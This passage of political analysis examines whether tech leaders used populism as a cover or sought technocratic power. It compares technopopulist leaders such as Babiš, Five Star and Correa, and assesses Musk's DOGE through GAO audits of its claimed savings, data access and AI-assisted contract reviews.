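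In The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026), Robert Reich, who was labor secretary under Bill Clinton, writes that neither party wanted to offend the rich people who paid for its campaigns, so Republicans aimed popular anger at immigrants, minorities and "coastal elites", while most Democrats aimed it at Trump. He cites a fall in workers' share of the economy from above 65 percent in 1947 to a record low of 52.9 percent in mid-2026. Most of that period came before Trump and the tech right, so the decline fits his account of two parties serving donors better than an explanation based on the alliance between Trump and the tech right.

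### What each part of the claim would need

These critics claim that tech leaders gained from the alliance, that populist appeals made the gain possible, and that tech leaders intended this. Each claim could be true even if the next is false.

The case that tech leaders gained from the alliance depends on whether Trump's allies received contracts, tax cuts or favorable rules that they would not otherwise have had. Greater wealth alone is not enough evidence, because a rising stock market also enriches owners who supported Harris. The case would be much weaker if the allies' companies did no better than rivals who stayed out of the alliance, or if they lost the policy disputes that mattered most to them. *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance* (Hart-Landsberg, 2026), a socialist critique, credits tech billionaires with securing more fossil fuel production, corporate tax cuts, subsidies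 for chip makers and data centers, and an AI-driven military. Some of these gains are doubtful evidence, because oil companies also wanted more drilling and the large federal subsidies for chip factories began under Joe Biden.

The claim about populist appeals depends on what would have happened without them. It would be strongest for a policy that most of Trump's voters oppose, if they voted for him anyway because they cared more about immigration. It would be weak if earlier governments had given tech companies much the same benefits without populist appeals, or if voters liked the policy. Hart-Landsberg unintentionally gives another reason for doubt when he says the billionaires owe much of their success to Trump largely sharing their agenda. If so, his agreement mattered more to their success than distracting voters did.

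Intention is the hardest part to prove, but neither theory behind the claim requires it. Winters's does not depend on a conspiracy, and Farrell says that Hacker and Pierson portray Republicans as "the unwitting architects of their own destiny". Good evidence of intention would be private messages in which tech leaders discussed using anger about the border or universities to get tax or AI policy through. Messages showing that they cared about those issues for their own sake, or had not expected to profit, would be evidence against it. Public statements help less, since someone using populism as a cover would be unlikely to say so. Profits don't show a plan either, because people often benefit from events they did not arrange.

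### Belief, backlash and knowing voters

Some tech leaders appear to believe what they say, and their beliefs concern much more than protecting their money. Hart-Landsberg quotes Zuckerberg's view that superintelligence is "now in sight" and cites Bezos's prediction that millions of giant space stations will each house up to a million people. Someone who expects such a future may think that taxes and regulation delay something wonderful. Thiel was also angry at universities long before he allied with Trump. Sincerity would weaken the claim that these men adopted populist causes as a disguise, but they could still have gained from those causes and seen that a popular movement was useful to them.

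Musk's experience is more of a problem. The conservative candidate he backed in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2025 lost, despite his $21 million effort. According to New Lines Magazine, Musk's unpopularity and the impression that he was trying to buy the seat did not help. The magazine also cites a poll in which the worst stigma attached to him was his role as a tech chief executive. Tesla's car sales fell that year while protesters gathered outside its showrooms, although the company also faced strong Chinese competition.

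A political shield should keep public anger away from the owner, but Musk's alliance with Trump attracted it. He would have been far less exposed if he had left politics to the quiet professionals Winters describes. He may still have sought protection and failed to get it, and he may have gained more from government than he lost in customers. The shield argument fits owners such as Bezos better, because they cooperated with Trump without campaigning for him.

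Voters may also know about the trade and accept it. The historian Gabriel Winant, who reviewed Hacker and Pierson for *Dissent* in 2021, rejected the assumption that workers naturally belong on the center-left and so need a special reason to vote for the right. Populist leaders can also make the bargain knowingly, as Bannon did. In a January 2025 interview, he called Musk an oligarch but also listed what Musk had brought the movement: support when it needed it, money and a social media platform for its allies in Europe, and the best chance of dismantling the administrative state. He accepted the help and planned to defeat the oligarchs later.

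Unlike Bannon, however, most voters do not follow politics for a living. Even Bannon wanted only part of the bargain, calling for more DOGE cuts while warning that "a lot of MAGA is on Medicaid", the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. It is easier to argue that voters knowingly accepted tax cuts, which Republicans have promised for decades, than that they knowingly accepted an AI policy, since AI was a minor issue in the 2024 campaign.

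Another objection is that the theory may fit whatever Trump does. If he sides with a tech company against populists, the theory's proponents can say the owners are in charge, and if he sides with the populists, they can call it a concession to keep voters from noticing the owners' control. Hägel made a similar complaint about Winters, whose theory assumes the rich are defending their wealth and so can be used to interpret almost anything they do as a defense of it.

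Critics can avoid explaining away every populist victory as a concession by saying in advance which disputes the populists should lose. If populism is mainly a cover, populists should win when the result does little harm to tech owners' interests, such as on the wording of a speech or the dismissal of an unpopular official. They should lose when the result would do those interests serious harm, such as on the supply of foreign engineers or the right of states to regulate AI. Repeated populist victories in disputes of the second kind would then count against the theory.

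### Combining the shield with technocracy

The same tech leaders could be both protecting their wealth and seeking power over government, and attacks on civil servants would help them do both. Voters who blame officials for their problems are not blaming owners, and each official who leaves makes room for a company's engineers or software. Bannon wanted DOGE to dismantle the administrative state, while Ehrett describes it as a "strike force of tech talent" that would also modernize the government. On this account, populists supply the votes and the anger, and tech owners take over some of the work that officials did.

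The two claims conflict over what tech leaders want from government. Someone who mainly wants to protect a fortune has little reason to govern and benefits from a state too weak to audit him, whereas a technocrat needs a state that can carry out his plans. SpaceX gives Musk some of both interests, because he benefits from weak regulators but also needs a government rich enough to buy rockets. His behavior would be most informative where power and profit conflict. Taking on public work that lost money would suggest that he wants to govern, while giving up influence over an agency once his contracts were safe would suggest that he mainly wants to protect his wealth.

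Technocracy also conflicts with using populism as a cover because technocrats want the public to recognize their expertise and defer to it, while a cover works best when people pay no attention to the owner. It was strange for Andreessen to say publicly that every society is an oligarchy, and for Thiel to say that freedom and democracy are incompatible, if they aimed to go unnoticed behind a movement that claims to speak for the people.

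## Whether populism and technocracy can be combined

Several politicians have won elections by presenting themselves as both experts and the voice of ordinary people. Political scientists call this technopopulism or technocratic populism. Their work weakens the argument that a populist movement could never accept technocrats, but it also suggests that leaders who win votes by promising expertise often leave independent experts with little power.

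### The people's will and expert reason

In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) compares populism and technocracy with "party government", in which parties represent groups with different interests and offer voters competing programs. The parties compromise or take turns in office, and voters can punish one that breaks its promises.

Populism and technocracy have four features in common, according to Caramani. Populists and technocrats both assume that a country has a single common interest that somebody can discover. Both therefore see little point in competing programs or compromise. Both want a direct relationship between leaders and people, with no parties in between. Both also reject accountability. Populists regard the leader and the people as one, so in their view the people would be punishing themselves if they punished the leader. Technocrats think voters are not competent to judge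 their work.

Populists look to the people's will to identify the common interest, while technocrats rely on scientific reasoning. Populists constantly mobilize voters and want leaders who resemble them. Technocrats think most voters lack the time and skill to decide well, so they involve voters as little as possible and want leaders who know more than voters do.

Suppose a city is considering a new highway through a poor neighborhood. Under party government, one party might speak for the commuters and another for the residents, and they might agree on a tunnel. Neither a populist mayor nor a technocratic one has a reason to bargain with the residents. The populist says the people want the highway and anyone against it is corrupt, while the technocrat says the traffic model has settled the matter and anyone against it is irrational.

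Caramani describes pure types, and he notes that real populists depart from theirs. They claim to carry out the people's instructions, but in practice they decide what the people want, so their voters have to trust their judgment much as they would a technocrat's. He calls this a "disguised mandate". It makes populism and technocracy easier to combine, because a leader who speaks for the people can announce that they want competent management and that he will provide it. The combination is harder to keep up when experts recommend something most voters dislike, because the leader then has to choose between the experts and the voters.

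### Elections without strong parties

Christopher Bickerton and Carlo Invernizzi Accetti explain in *Technopopulism* (2021) that so many politicians now make both appeals because European parties have lost their roots in particular groups. For much of the twentieth century, a socialist party could promise factory workers higher wages at their employers' expense, because unions brought in many of its votes. A Christian democratic party could rely on churchgoers in the same way. As unions, churches and party membership shrank, politicians had to seek votes from the whole electorate, and a promise to one group could lose them support elsewhere.

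Candidates can still appeal to almost everyone by claiming to speak for the people as a whole and to be able to solve their problems. Bickerton and Invernizzi Accetti argue that political competition now rewards politicians who make both claims, and that this contest has partly replaced the one between left and right. Their examples include Tony Blair's New Labour and Emmanuel Macron as well as parties that most people would call populist. Because the examples are so varied and few candidates would deny either claim, the theory risks covering nearly every modern politician. It is more informative about those who also reject parties and compromise.

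*The State as a Firm* (Buštíková and Guasti, 2019) describes a narrower type, technocratic populism, in which leaders attack the political elite and promise expert solutions for "ordinary people". The leader is often a businessman who offers to run the state like a company, with citizens as shareholders, elections as shareholder meetings, and the prime minister as the chief executive they appoint. Unlike the residents of Yarvin's company-states, these citizens can vote, but the leader encourages them to leave politics to him between elections. Buštíková and Guasti add that technocratic populism does not necessarily lead to technocratic rule. A leader can use it to seek support without letting experts decide anything.

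### Five Star, Babiš and Correa in office

Comedian Beppe Grillo and internet consultant Gianroberto Casaleggio founded Italy's Five Star Movement in 2009 as a revolt against professional politicians. Both claimed that the web let ordinary citizens pool their knowledge and govern without parties. The expertise they had in mind was the combined knowledge of members such as nurses, engineers and teachers. The movement also attacked the European Union, as City Journal notes, although the EU is itself largely technocratic.

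Members chose candidates and voted on major decisions through an online platform called Rousseau, but the leaders decided when to hold a vote and how to word the question. In February 2021 they asked members whether to support a government under Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. The wording mentioned a new environment ministry and included a promise to defend the movement's achievements. About 59 percent of those voting said yes, so a movement that had promised to remove the elite joined a government led by one of Europe's best-known technocrats.

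Five Star had won almost a third of the vote in 2018 and formed a government with the right-wing League. The new prime minister, Giuseppe Conte, was a law professor who had never held elected office. He introduced himself as the people's defense lawyer, which appealed to both expertise and populism. That December the Five Star health minister, Giulia Grillo, dismissed all 30 appointed members of the Higher Health Council, which advises the government on medicine. Grillo, herself a physician, appointed other specialists within months. During the pandemic Conte relied heavily on a new scientific committee. Five Star's ministers still used experts, but they treated an established advisory body as something each government could replace.

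Andrej Babiš, one of the richest men in the Czech Republic, made a different claim to expertise. He said he had built a large company and could manage the state the same way. His party, ANO, has almost no members, and he told the *Financial Times* in 2016, "The party is me." According to Hanley and Vachudova (2018), ANO won 18.65 percent of the vote in its breakthrough election in 2013 by accusing the established parties of corruption and incompetence. Babiš became finance minister the following year.

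Buštíková and Guasti analyzed more than 1,500 of Babiš's posts on Twitter, along with his blog, a book and leaked recordings. He filled them with figures on tax revenue, as well as on his weight and the price of his apartment under communism. When he cut the tax on draft beer, he described the cut in one post as help for pub owners and in another as a favor to everyone who likes to go out for a beer. He also handed out doughnuts on the Prague subway. His business record was less independent of politics than he suggested. Buštíková and Guasti cite a book by the journalist Jaroslav Kmenta, who found that state loan guarantees and subsidies had helped make Babiš rich and that the state had become his company's most important client.

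After ANO won the 2017 election, Babiš, its populist leader, tried to govern with a cabinet of his own ministers and nonpartisan experts. Parliament stopped this experiment in technocratic government by rejecting the cabinet in a confidence vote. Babiš then formed a coalition with the Social Democrats, with the Communists' support.

The pandemic forced Babiš to choose between experts and public opinion. In August 2020 his health minister announced that masks would return in September, then withdrew much of the plan within days. Infections soared, and Babiš admitted that relaxing the rules had been a mistake. He gave the health ministry to an epidemiologist, whom he soon removed for breaking the government's restrictions. In April 2021 another physician lost the post after refusing to allow Russia's Sputnik vaccine without approval from the EU's regulator. The Czech president had demanded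 his dismissal. This record fits well with the pattern that Guasti and Buštíková (2020) describe in *Varieties of Technocratic Populism around the World*, in which experts "serve at the pleasure of the populist leader", who keeps the popular ones and replaces the others. They also report that Babiš's government bypassed established channels for handling a crisis.

Babiš lost office in 2021 but won again in October 2025, with 34.5 percent of the vote. He became prime minister that December in a coalition with the far-right Freedom and Direct Democracy party and the Motorists, a right-wing party opposed to EU climate policy. Before taking office, he promised to put his company, Agrofert, in a trust. Researchers disagree about how technocratic he still is. *From Anti-Politician Technocratism to Anti-Immigrant Nativism?*, a content analysis of his and ANO's Facebook posts before elections between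 2013 and 2023, found that populism stayed fairly strong while the contrast between good managers and bad politicians faded. Buštíková says in ECPS's *Babiš’s Victory in Czechia Is a Big Win for Illiberalism in Europe* that he has become a paternal figure who promises redistribution. But the political scientist Vlastimil Havlík, in ECPS's *Babiš’s Government Is Not Good News for the Quality of Czech Democracy*, says Babiš still presents himself as a skillful manager. The contrast in the Facebook posts may have faded because voters needed less convincing of his competence once they had seen him govern, or because his claims about it became less useful after the pandemic.

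Outside Europe, Rafael Correa of Ecuador came closer to putting experts in charge. He was an economics professor with a doctorate from the University of Illinois, and he won the presidency in 2006 by attacking the "partyocracy" that he said had captured the country. His movement ran no candidates for Congress that year. In office he gave academics senior posts and expanded a national planning agency, which wrote detailed development plans. He explained his policies in long weekly broadcasts, where he also insulted journalists and opponents. The sociologist Carlos de la Torre used Correa as his example in "Technocratic Populism in Ecuador" (2013).

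Correa's experts had authority over others. In 2012, for example, regulators closed 14 universities that had failed a quality review. But the experts had much less independence from Correa, who was an economist himself, and an economist's power depended on agreeing with him. The 2008 constitution ended the central bank's autonomy and gave the executive sole power over monetary and financial policy, and the government later borrowed heavily from the bank.

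Correa was not an exception in Latin America. According to Guasti and Buštíková, research by Rodrigo Barrenechea and Eduardo Dargent found that populists and technocrats in the region coexist more often than they fight. Whether they coexist depends largely on the economic conditions when the populist took power and on whether he had promised a specific program.

In all three countries, populist leaders brought experts into government, which we would not expect if the incompatibility argument were right. But none of them gave those experts the independence of central bankers, whom politicians cannot dismiss for giving unwelcome answers.

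### What voters want from experts

Surveys also show that populist voters do not reject expertise altogether. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) asked citizens in nine European countries whether an elite should lead, whether experts should have more say and whether politicians can be trusted. About 12 percent held consistently technocratic views. Populist citizens disliked the idea of an elite, as expected, but like the technocratic group they distrusted politicians and wanted more expertise in politics.

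A later survey, conducted online in December 2020, covered about 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States. *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen* (Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, 2024) uses a statistical method to group the survey's respondents by how similar their answers were. Overall, 16.3 percent were technocratic, 14.1 percent populist and 15.3 percent supporters of party democracy. The remaining half or so gave middling or inconsistent answers. The United States had the smallest technocratic group, at 12.1 percent, and the largest populist one, at 19.1 percent, although several other countries were close on each measure. The populist group again wanted more expertise. The pandemic may have strengthened that wish, since people were waiting for vaccines, but Bertsou and Caramani had found the same thing before the pandemic.

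Many more people like the general idea of expert government than belong to these groups. LSE (2016) reported that more than half of Americans thought it fairly or very good to have experts make political decisions. A person can agree with that and still object to an elite. *The technocratic side of populist attitudes* used a 2023 survey in Spain to look for people who hold both sets of views, and found that the largest group wanted both rule by the people and a role for experts in political decisions. Other research in Spain, which Guasti and Buštíková summarize, suggests that many people want experts to advise elected politicians, not replace them.

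It also matters which kind of expert respondents have in mind. In *The Preferred Governing Actors of Populist Supporters*, Pilet, Vittori and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,500 people in each of eight European countries to rate populist parties from 0 to 100, then compared the ratings with support for giving power to different kinds of people. Those who liked left-wing populist parties also tended to want a greater role for scientific experts. For right-wing populist parties, the link was so weak that it may have been due to chance. Supporters of both kinds of party were more favorable than other citizens to giving power to business leaders, generals and religious leaders, which the study combined into one category, and this link was stronger on the right.

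If Trump's voters resemble right-wing populists in Europe, they could welcome Musk into government while approving of cuts to scientific agencies. The study is only indirect evidence of this, since it did not include the United States and measured support for business leaders together with support for generals and clergy.

Wanting experts in government is also different from believing a particular expert. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?*, a 2026 study, combined surveys of more than 7,500 people in five countries with experiments in which participants judged examples of expert advice. Populists were less willing to accept the advice, mainly because they more often thought it was badly reasoned or politically biased. Stronger arguments persuaded them about as much as they persuaded everyone else. A politician could therefore appeal to populists by saying that the existing experts are biased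 and promising to bring in honest ones.

### Musk's politics from 2024 to 2025

Musk meets only some of Caramani's criteria, but he matches most of the features that populism and technocracy share. On inauguration day he thanked Trump's supporters for making the future of civilization safe, a claim that treats everyone as having one common interest and leaves little room for honest disagreement. In July 2025 he asked his followers on X whether to start a party to gain independence from what he said some would call a "uniparty". About 65 percent of more than 1.2 million votes were in favor, and he announced the party the next day. Like the leaders of Five Star, he chose the question and the timing. He soon dropped the project without asking his followers again. He also showed little patience with courts. In February 2025 he called for the impeachment of a judge who had restricted DOGE's access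 to Treasury data.

Musk drew on both populism and technocracy where they differ. He justified his authority mostly in populist terms. In a Fox News interview that February, he argued that the president represents the people, so officials who obstruct him obstruct the people's will. If that happens, he said, "we don't live in a democracy, we live in a bureaucracy." But his argument for competence was technocratic. He and Ramaswamy had promised to recruit brilliant technical minds, and at Trump's first cabinet meeting of the term, Musk wore a shirt reading "Tech Support" and said his team was fixing the government's computers.

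Musk's view of voters was closer to populism. A technocrat assumes that voters know too little to judge, whereas Musk told X users after the 2024 election, "You are the media now." He also spoke at rallies and paid for a large campaign to get Trump's supporters to vote. Technocrats in Caramani's sense don't mobilize the public, and Buštíková and Guasti's technocratic populists prefer it to be passive. Unlike Babiš, who talked about his old East German car, Musk didn't try very hard to seem ordinary. Much of his appeal rests on the belief that he can do things other people cannot.

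Technopopulism is therefore a reasonably good description of how Musk sought support, but it fits his position in government less well because the theory describes parties and leaders who compete for office. Nobody elected Musk, he cannot become president because he is a naturalized citizen, and the mandate he cited was Trump's. Buštíková and Guasti name Trump among the businessmen who have promised to run the state as a firm. In their terms, Trump was the populist leader, and Musk resembled the experts whom such a leader appoints and can dismiss. But unlike a Czech health minister, Musk had paid for much of his leader's campaign, and he still controlled the country's main launch company after he left government.

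Musk's business success is also a different qualification from the one technocracy requires. Van der Veer and Onderco (2025) write in *Representation matters* that people with technocratic attitudes want an elite whose authority comes from neutrality as well as competence. Building SpaceX is good evidence that Musk can organize engineers and cut the cost of a rocket, but weak evidence that he knows how many people a benefits agency needs. His companies' contracts with the government also gave him a stake in what it did. Guasti and Buštíková count skill gained in business as expertise, so their definition can include Musk and Babiš. A stricter definition would exclude both, because each asked for power over a state that was also one of his most important customers.

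## What Musk's Department of Government Efficiency showed

DOGE is the clearest case of an American tech leader exercising state power. For four months Musk and his staff worked inside federal agencies, and auditors, courts and journalists have since documented much of what they did. If tech leaders want government by experts, people who understood each agency's work should have made the decisions. If a populist movement was in charge, DOGE should have done what voters wanted and kept their support. If populism is a cover for the interests of the wealthy, Musk should have gained more than he lost.

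### Advisers with access to every system

Trump created DOGE on inauguration day with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). Only Congress can create a federal department, so he renamed the United States Digital Service, which Barack Obama's administration had set up to improve government technology. He placed a temporary organization inside it that would end on July 4, 2026. The order's stated purpose was to modernize federal software, and it did not mention layoffs or spending cuts.

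Each agency head had to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. The team would advise the agency head, who kept the legal power to decide. But Trump told agencies to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. In February 2025 he gave the teams a role in planning hiring, choosing regulations to repeal, and reviewing contracts and grants.

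In *DOGE* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, identified 206 DOGE staff with positions in the president's own offices. Of these, 27 were special government employees, the temporary status that Musk also held. The count leaves out anyone who worked only at an agency. *Elon Musk's Demolition Crew*, a ProPublica project by Asher-Schapiro, Bing and colleagues that tracks DOGE's staff, found that many came from Musk's companies or those of his allies.

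In *He spent 11 months inside DOGE* (Dwoskin, 2026), Tyler Hassen, a Houston oil executive, describes how he was recruited. He went to an address in Washington that turned out to be a SpaceX office. His first task was to read the Commerce Department's website and, within days, find two to five ideas to present to Musk. He later held a senior post at the Interior Department.

Officials who resisted the teams often lost their jobs. The Treasury's most senior career official left after refusing to let DOGE into the government's payment systems. At USAID, the foreign aid agency, the administration put two security officials on leave after they tried to keep DOGE staff away from restricted material. *Blockers and Grifters* (Moynihan, 2026), a review of Michael Lewis's book about such officials, recounts that Musk called them "blockers" and told his staff to fire them. A DOGE team could only advise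 the head of an agency, but its advice carried great weight when everyone knew Musk had the president's support.

Musk's legal position was never clear. In February 2025 a White House official told a court that he was a senior adviser with no formal authority to make decisions. Two weeks later Trump told Congress that Musk headed DOGE. In March a federal judge in Maryland ruled that Musk had probably violated the Constitution by closing USAID's headquarters, because only a properly appointed officer may use that kind of power. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later.

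### Savings promised, claimed and confirmed

At a rally in October 2024, Musk said he could cut "at least $2 trillion" from the federal budget. That was more than Congress approves each year in its regular spending bills, which exclude Social Security, Medicare and interest on the debt. By January he was calling $1 trillion a good result. When DOGE formally expired in July 2026, it claimed to have saved $215 billion (Mion, 2026, *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline*).

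DOGE listed about half of this amount, $110 billion, on a web page it called the Wall of Receipts. GAO spent more than a year checking the entries against government databases and published its findings in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

| Ended or reduced | Savings DOGE claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $61.0 billion | Only 43 percent of the claimed savings came from contracts that agencies had fully or partly terminated |
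| Grants | $49.2 billion | GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the savings |
| Leases | $113 million | The savings came to $31.8 million, before moving costs and termination fees |

GAO did not offer its own total for contracts and grants because DOGE's data were too poor and its staff did not answer questions.

DOGE's formula overstated the savings from many canceled contracts. It took a contract's ceiling, the most the government could spend on it, and subtracted the money already committed. Suppose an agency can order up to $20 million of work under a contract and has committed $6 million. If the agency cancels the contract, DOGE's formula gives a saving of $14 million. But if the agency expected to order only $9 million of work in total, it saves at most $3 million. It saves less if it has to compensate the contractor, and nothing if it pays another firm $3 million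 to finish the job.

DOGE similarly claimed $4 billion in savings from a ten-year Air Force contract to modernize computer networks at more than 187 sites. The Air Force had lowered the contract's ceiling from $12.5 billion to $8.75 billion but had not ended the contract. A lower ceiling saves money only if the Air Force then buys less. An official told GAO that if spending approached the new ceiling, the Air Force could raise it again and probably would.

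GAO could compare DOGE's claim with the money left on another contract, for a public health registry. DOGE reported $14.7 million in savings on the $21.3 million contract, but the Department of Health and Human Services never terminated it. When the contract expired, the department recovered $141,489 in unspent money, less than 1 percent of what DOGE had claimed. DOGE also continued to claim $1.7 billion in savings on a military health contract after agreeing with defense officials to leave it alone.

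GAO examined 21 contracts closely and found that agencies had freed $77.8 million across them. DOGE had claimed $5.7 billion in savings for just two of the 21. About $50 million of the freed money came from a contract for COVID-19 testing support, for which DOGE had claimed no savings. The sample was small, and GAO warns against generalizing from it. Some of the lower contract ceilings may also prevent spending in future years.

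Total federal spending rose from about $6.75 trillion in fiscal 2024 to about $7.0 trillion in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Most of the increase came from benefits and interest payments that DOGE had no power to change. But spending on contracts and grants, which DOGE could influence, also rose, from $1.97 trillion to $2.03 trillion. The comparison is slightly unfair to DOGE because fiscal 2025 began almost four months before DOGE did.

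DOGE had a much greater effect on the workforce, which shrank by about a tenth. DefenseScoop reported that all 22 large agencies that gave GAO their figures had fewer staff at the start of 2026 than at the end of 2024. DOGE did not cause the whole decline, since Trump had also frozen hiring. But about 154,000 people accepted an offer to resign with several months' pay. The government emailed the offer under the subject line "Fork in the Road", words Musk had used in an ultimatum to Twitter's employees in 2022.

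Cutting staff did little to reduce spending because civilian pay and benefits make up only about 5 percent of the federal budget. Cutting a tenth of the staff saves about half of 1 percent of the budget, and some of the cuts cost the government money. According to *DOGE vs. Civic Tech* (Moynihan, 2026), an inspector general found that job losses at the IRS had reduced the amount it collected from wealthy people who underpaid their taxes.

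### Linked databases and automated reviews

DOGE's work on government data attracted less attention than its layoffs, but its effects may last longer. Federal agencies have traditionally kept their records separate, partly because a 1974 privacy law restricts what they may share. Trump ordered DOGE to help connect those records.

At the Treasury, one DOGE employee had access to three payment systems in early 2025, according to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026). He could view and copy the data, and for a time the Treasury mistakenly let him change and delete records in one system. GAO found no evidence that he changed or deleted any. However, he sent unencrypted payment information to another agency's DOGE team without approval, as Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* reports.

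The Social Security Administration holds personal records on almost everyone in the country. In March 2025 a federal judge barred DOGE from most of them, but in June the Supreme Court restored its access while the case continued. In January 2026 the government admitted that some of what it had told the courts was incomplete. A DOGE employee had sent the Department of Homeland Security an encrypted file with the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, and Social Security staff could no longer open the file. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reported that other DOGE employees had shared data through an outside company's server, and that Social Security did not know what they had shared or whether it was still there.

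One employee had also signed an agreement to share data with a political group that wanted to "overturn election results". Social Security referred two cases for possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity, according to Government Executive's *DOGE officials face Hatch Act referrals* (2026). In 2026 the judge allowed the plaintiffs to investigate whether DOGE had defied her orders, according to Law360's *Gov't Arg. For DOGE Access Stay Is 'Red Herring,' Judge Says*.

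DOGE also helped Homeland Security rebuild SAVE, a system Congress created in 1986 to check immigrants' eligibility for benefits. The new version draws on Social Security records, so state officials can use it to check whether registered voters are citizens. Those records are often out of date for people who became citizens as adults. In Texas, some of the 2,724 voters the state flagged as possible noncitizens had shown proof of citizenship when they registered.

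The League of Women Voters and others sued over the new system and won in a district court. In *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused on September 4 to suspend that decision, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. Later that month, the Supreme Court allowed the department to use the database before the midterm elections, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Revives DHS Voter Citizenship Database*. Musk had left government more than a year earlier.

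DOGE's staff used AI to speed up decisions that would normally take specialists months. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program that used a language model to identify "munchable" contracts, meaning those the department could cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and found that the model processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It also made up contract values, listing more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth about $35,000. Lavingia admitted the program had made mistakes and said nobody should act on its results without checking them. The department said its staff had reviewed the contracts before canceling any.

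*The Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that another DOGE tool was meant to help eliminate half of about 200,000 federal regulations. The housing department had used it on more than 1,000 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had misread the law in several places, wrongly concluding that rules went beyond what Congress had authorized. Deciding which rules a law requires is a job for people who know that law well, so the tool saved time only when it read the law correctly.

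### What became of DOGE

In November 2025 the government's personnel director, Scott Kupor, told Reuters "That doesn't exist" when asked about DOGE (*DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025). Kupor then complained of selective editing, and DOGE denied the report on social media (Phillips, *DOGE Refutes Report That It 'Doesn't Exist' Anymore*, 2025). The following month two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE's work was continuing. Both accounts were partly right, because DOGE no longer had a central leadership but many of its people had moved into ordinary government jobs.

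The temporary organization expired on schedule in July 2026. The renamed Digital Service still legally exists, though Moynihan, a professor of public policy, thinks it is inactive. Some of Musk's allies worked in the National Design Studio, a White House office that redesigns government websites, according to Raw Story's *'Chainsaw-wielding': Insiders reveal secret DOGE team lurks behind Trump duds* (2026). Others left to start businesses. Political Wire's *A Former DOGE Operative Won a Federal Contract* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the health department advertised a $200,000 modernization contract, closed the bidding after four days and gave the work to a company owned by a former DOGE member.

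In *Why Did DOGE Exist?*, Noah (2026) concluded from such cases that DOGE's staff had wanted a share of government spending all along. Contracts awarded a year later raise questions about favoritism, but they are weak evidence of what the staff wanted when they joined. *Musk's swamp-drainers told to brace for reckoning after cashing in* (Raw Story, 2026) reports that former members have been warned to expect scrutiny from a Democratic Congress.

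A full account of DOGE may be hard to write because the White House has declined to publish a review of it. Moynihan also notes that the GAO found DOGE had deleted records needed to check whether it had entered sensitive systems. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over a watchdog group's request for DOGE's documents (CBS News, *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access*).

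### Expertise, consent and self-interest

DOGE's staff included skilled programmers, but few of them were experts in the work they were judging. A standard DOGE team had an engineer and a lawyer but no one who was required to know about medicine, farming or foreign aid. Hassen's first assignment was to find improvements at a department he was still reading about. The administration also dismantled the government's own technology groups. Moynihan contrasts DOGE with the "civic tech" specialists it displaced, who had worked at the Digital Service and a similar office called 18F. These specialists had years of experience with federal systems and began by studying the people who used a service, so a technocrat who wanted better software would have promoted them.

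DOGE was much closer to rule by engineering methods than to rule by experts. Its staff treated contracts, regulations and employees as data to sort quickly, and often learned what purpose these served only after cutting them. In February 2025, for example, the government dismissed hundreds of people who worked on nuclear weapons safety, then tried to rehire most of them within days.

Trump could reasonably claim popular consent for the idea of DOGE. Two months before the election, he promised an efficiency commission led by Musk. In an NBC News poll in March 2025, 46 percent of voters thought creating DOGE was a good idea and 40 percent thought it was a bad one. But 47 percent viewed DOGE itself negatively and 41 percent positively. In a late April poll by *The Washington Post*, ABC News and Ipsos, 57 percent of Americans disapproved of how Musk was doing his job and 35 percent approved.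 Most Republicans still supported Musk, so he had lost the wider public's consent but kept that of Trump's movement.

Musk's conflicts of interest are the best evidence for the view that DOGE served its leader. His companies sold services to agencies he was reviewing, and other agencies regulated them. The White House said he would decide for himself when he had a conflict and should step aside. In February 2025 the Food and Drug Administration dismissed staff who were reviewing Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, though it soon asked some to return. DOGE also helped shut down most work at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau while X was preparing a payments service that the bureau could have overseen.

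Democratic staff on a Senate committee estimated in April 2025 that Musk's companies faced at least $2.37 billion in potential penalties when Trump took office. A report from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office lists other official actions that it says benefited him, as *Difficulties Documenting DOGE* (2026) notes. Both accounts come from his opponents, and agencies might not have imposed the penalties. Outsiders also lack the records to check these claims. Nine agencies told GAO about 64 DOGE staff, of whom only 38 had filed financial disclosures with those agencies. Some of the others may have filed elsewhere, but the White House did not give GAO access to its records.

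Self-interest explains some of DOGE's targets but not its overall pattern. Musk had little to gain from closing USAID or canceling humanities grants, and the work made him unpopular. His hostility to the civil service seems to have been sincere, and it sometimes coincided with his business interests.

Musk's authority also depended on Trump throughout. After cabinet members complained in March 2025, Trump told them that they, not Musk, would decide whom to dismiss, and asked for a "scalpel" instead of a "hatchet". Musk left government less than three months later. After they fell out, he could not stop Trump from signing a budget law that ended tax credits for buyers of electric cars. Because Trump could withdraw Musk's power so easily, he resembles a patrimonial ruler more than a front man for an oligarchy. But Trump could withdraw only the power he had given Musk, so state symbiosis outlasted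 DOGE.

Slobodian takes Musk's months in Washington as proof that Musk was bad at governing. The audits support this view on savings and record-keeping, and the polls support it on public consent. Slobodian also generalizes from this failure to tech chiefs as a group, which is less clearly justified. Musk chose to work extraordinarily fast, with little interest in the agencies' laws or routines, and another executive might have been more patient. Moynihan suggests treating DOGE's failure as a test of theories about how to change government, since Musk had more wealth and freedom to act than almost any reformer before him.

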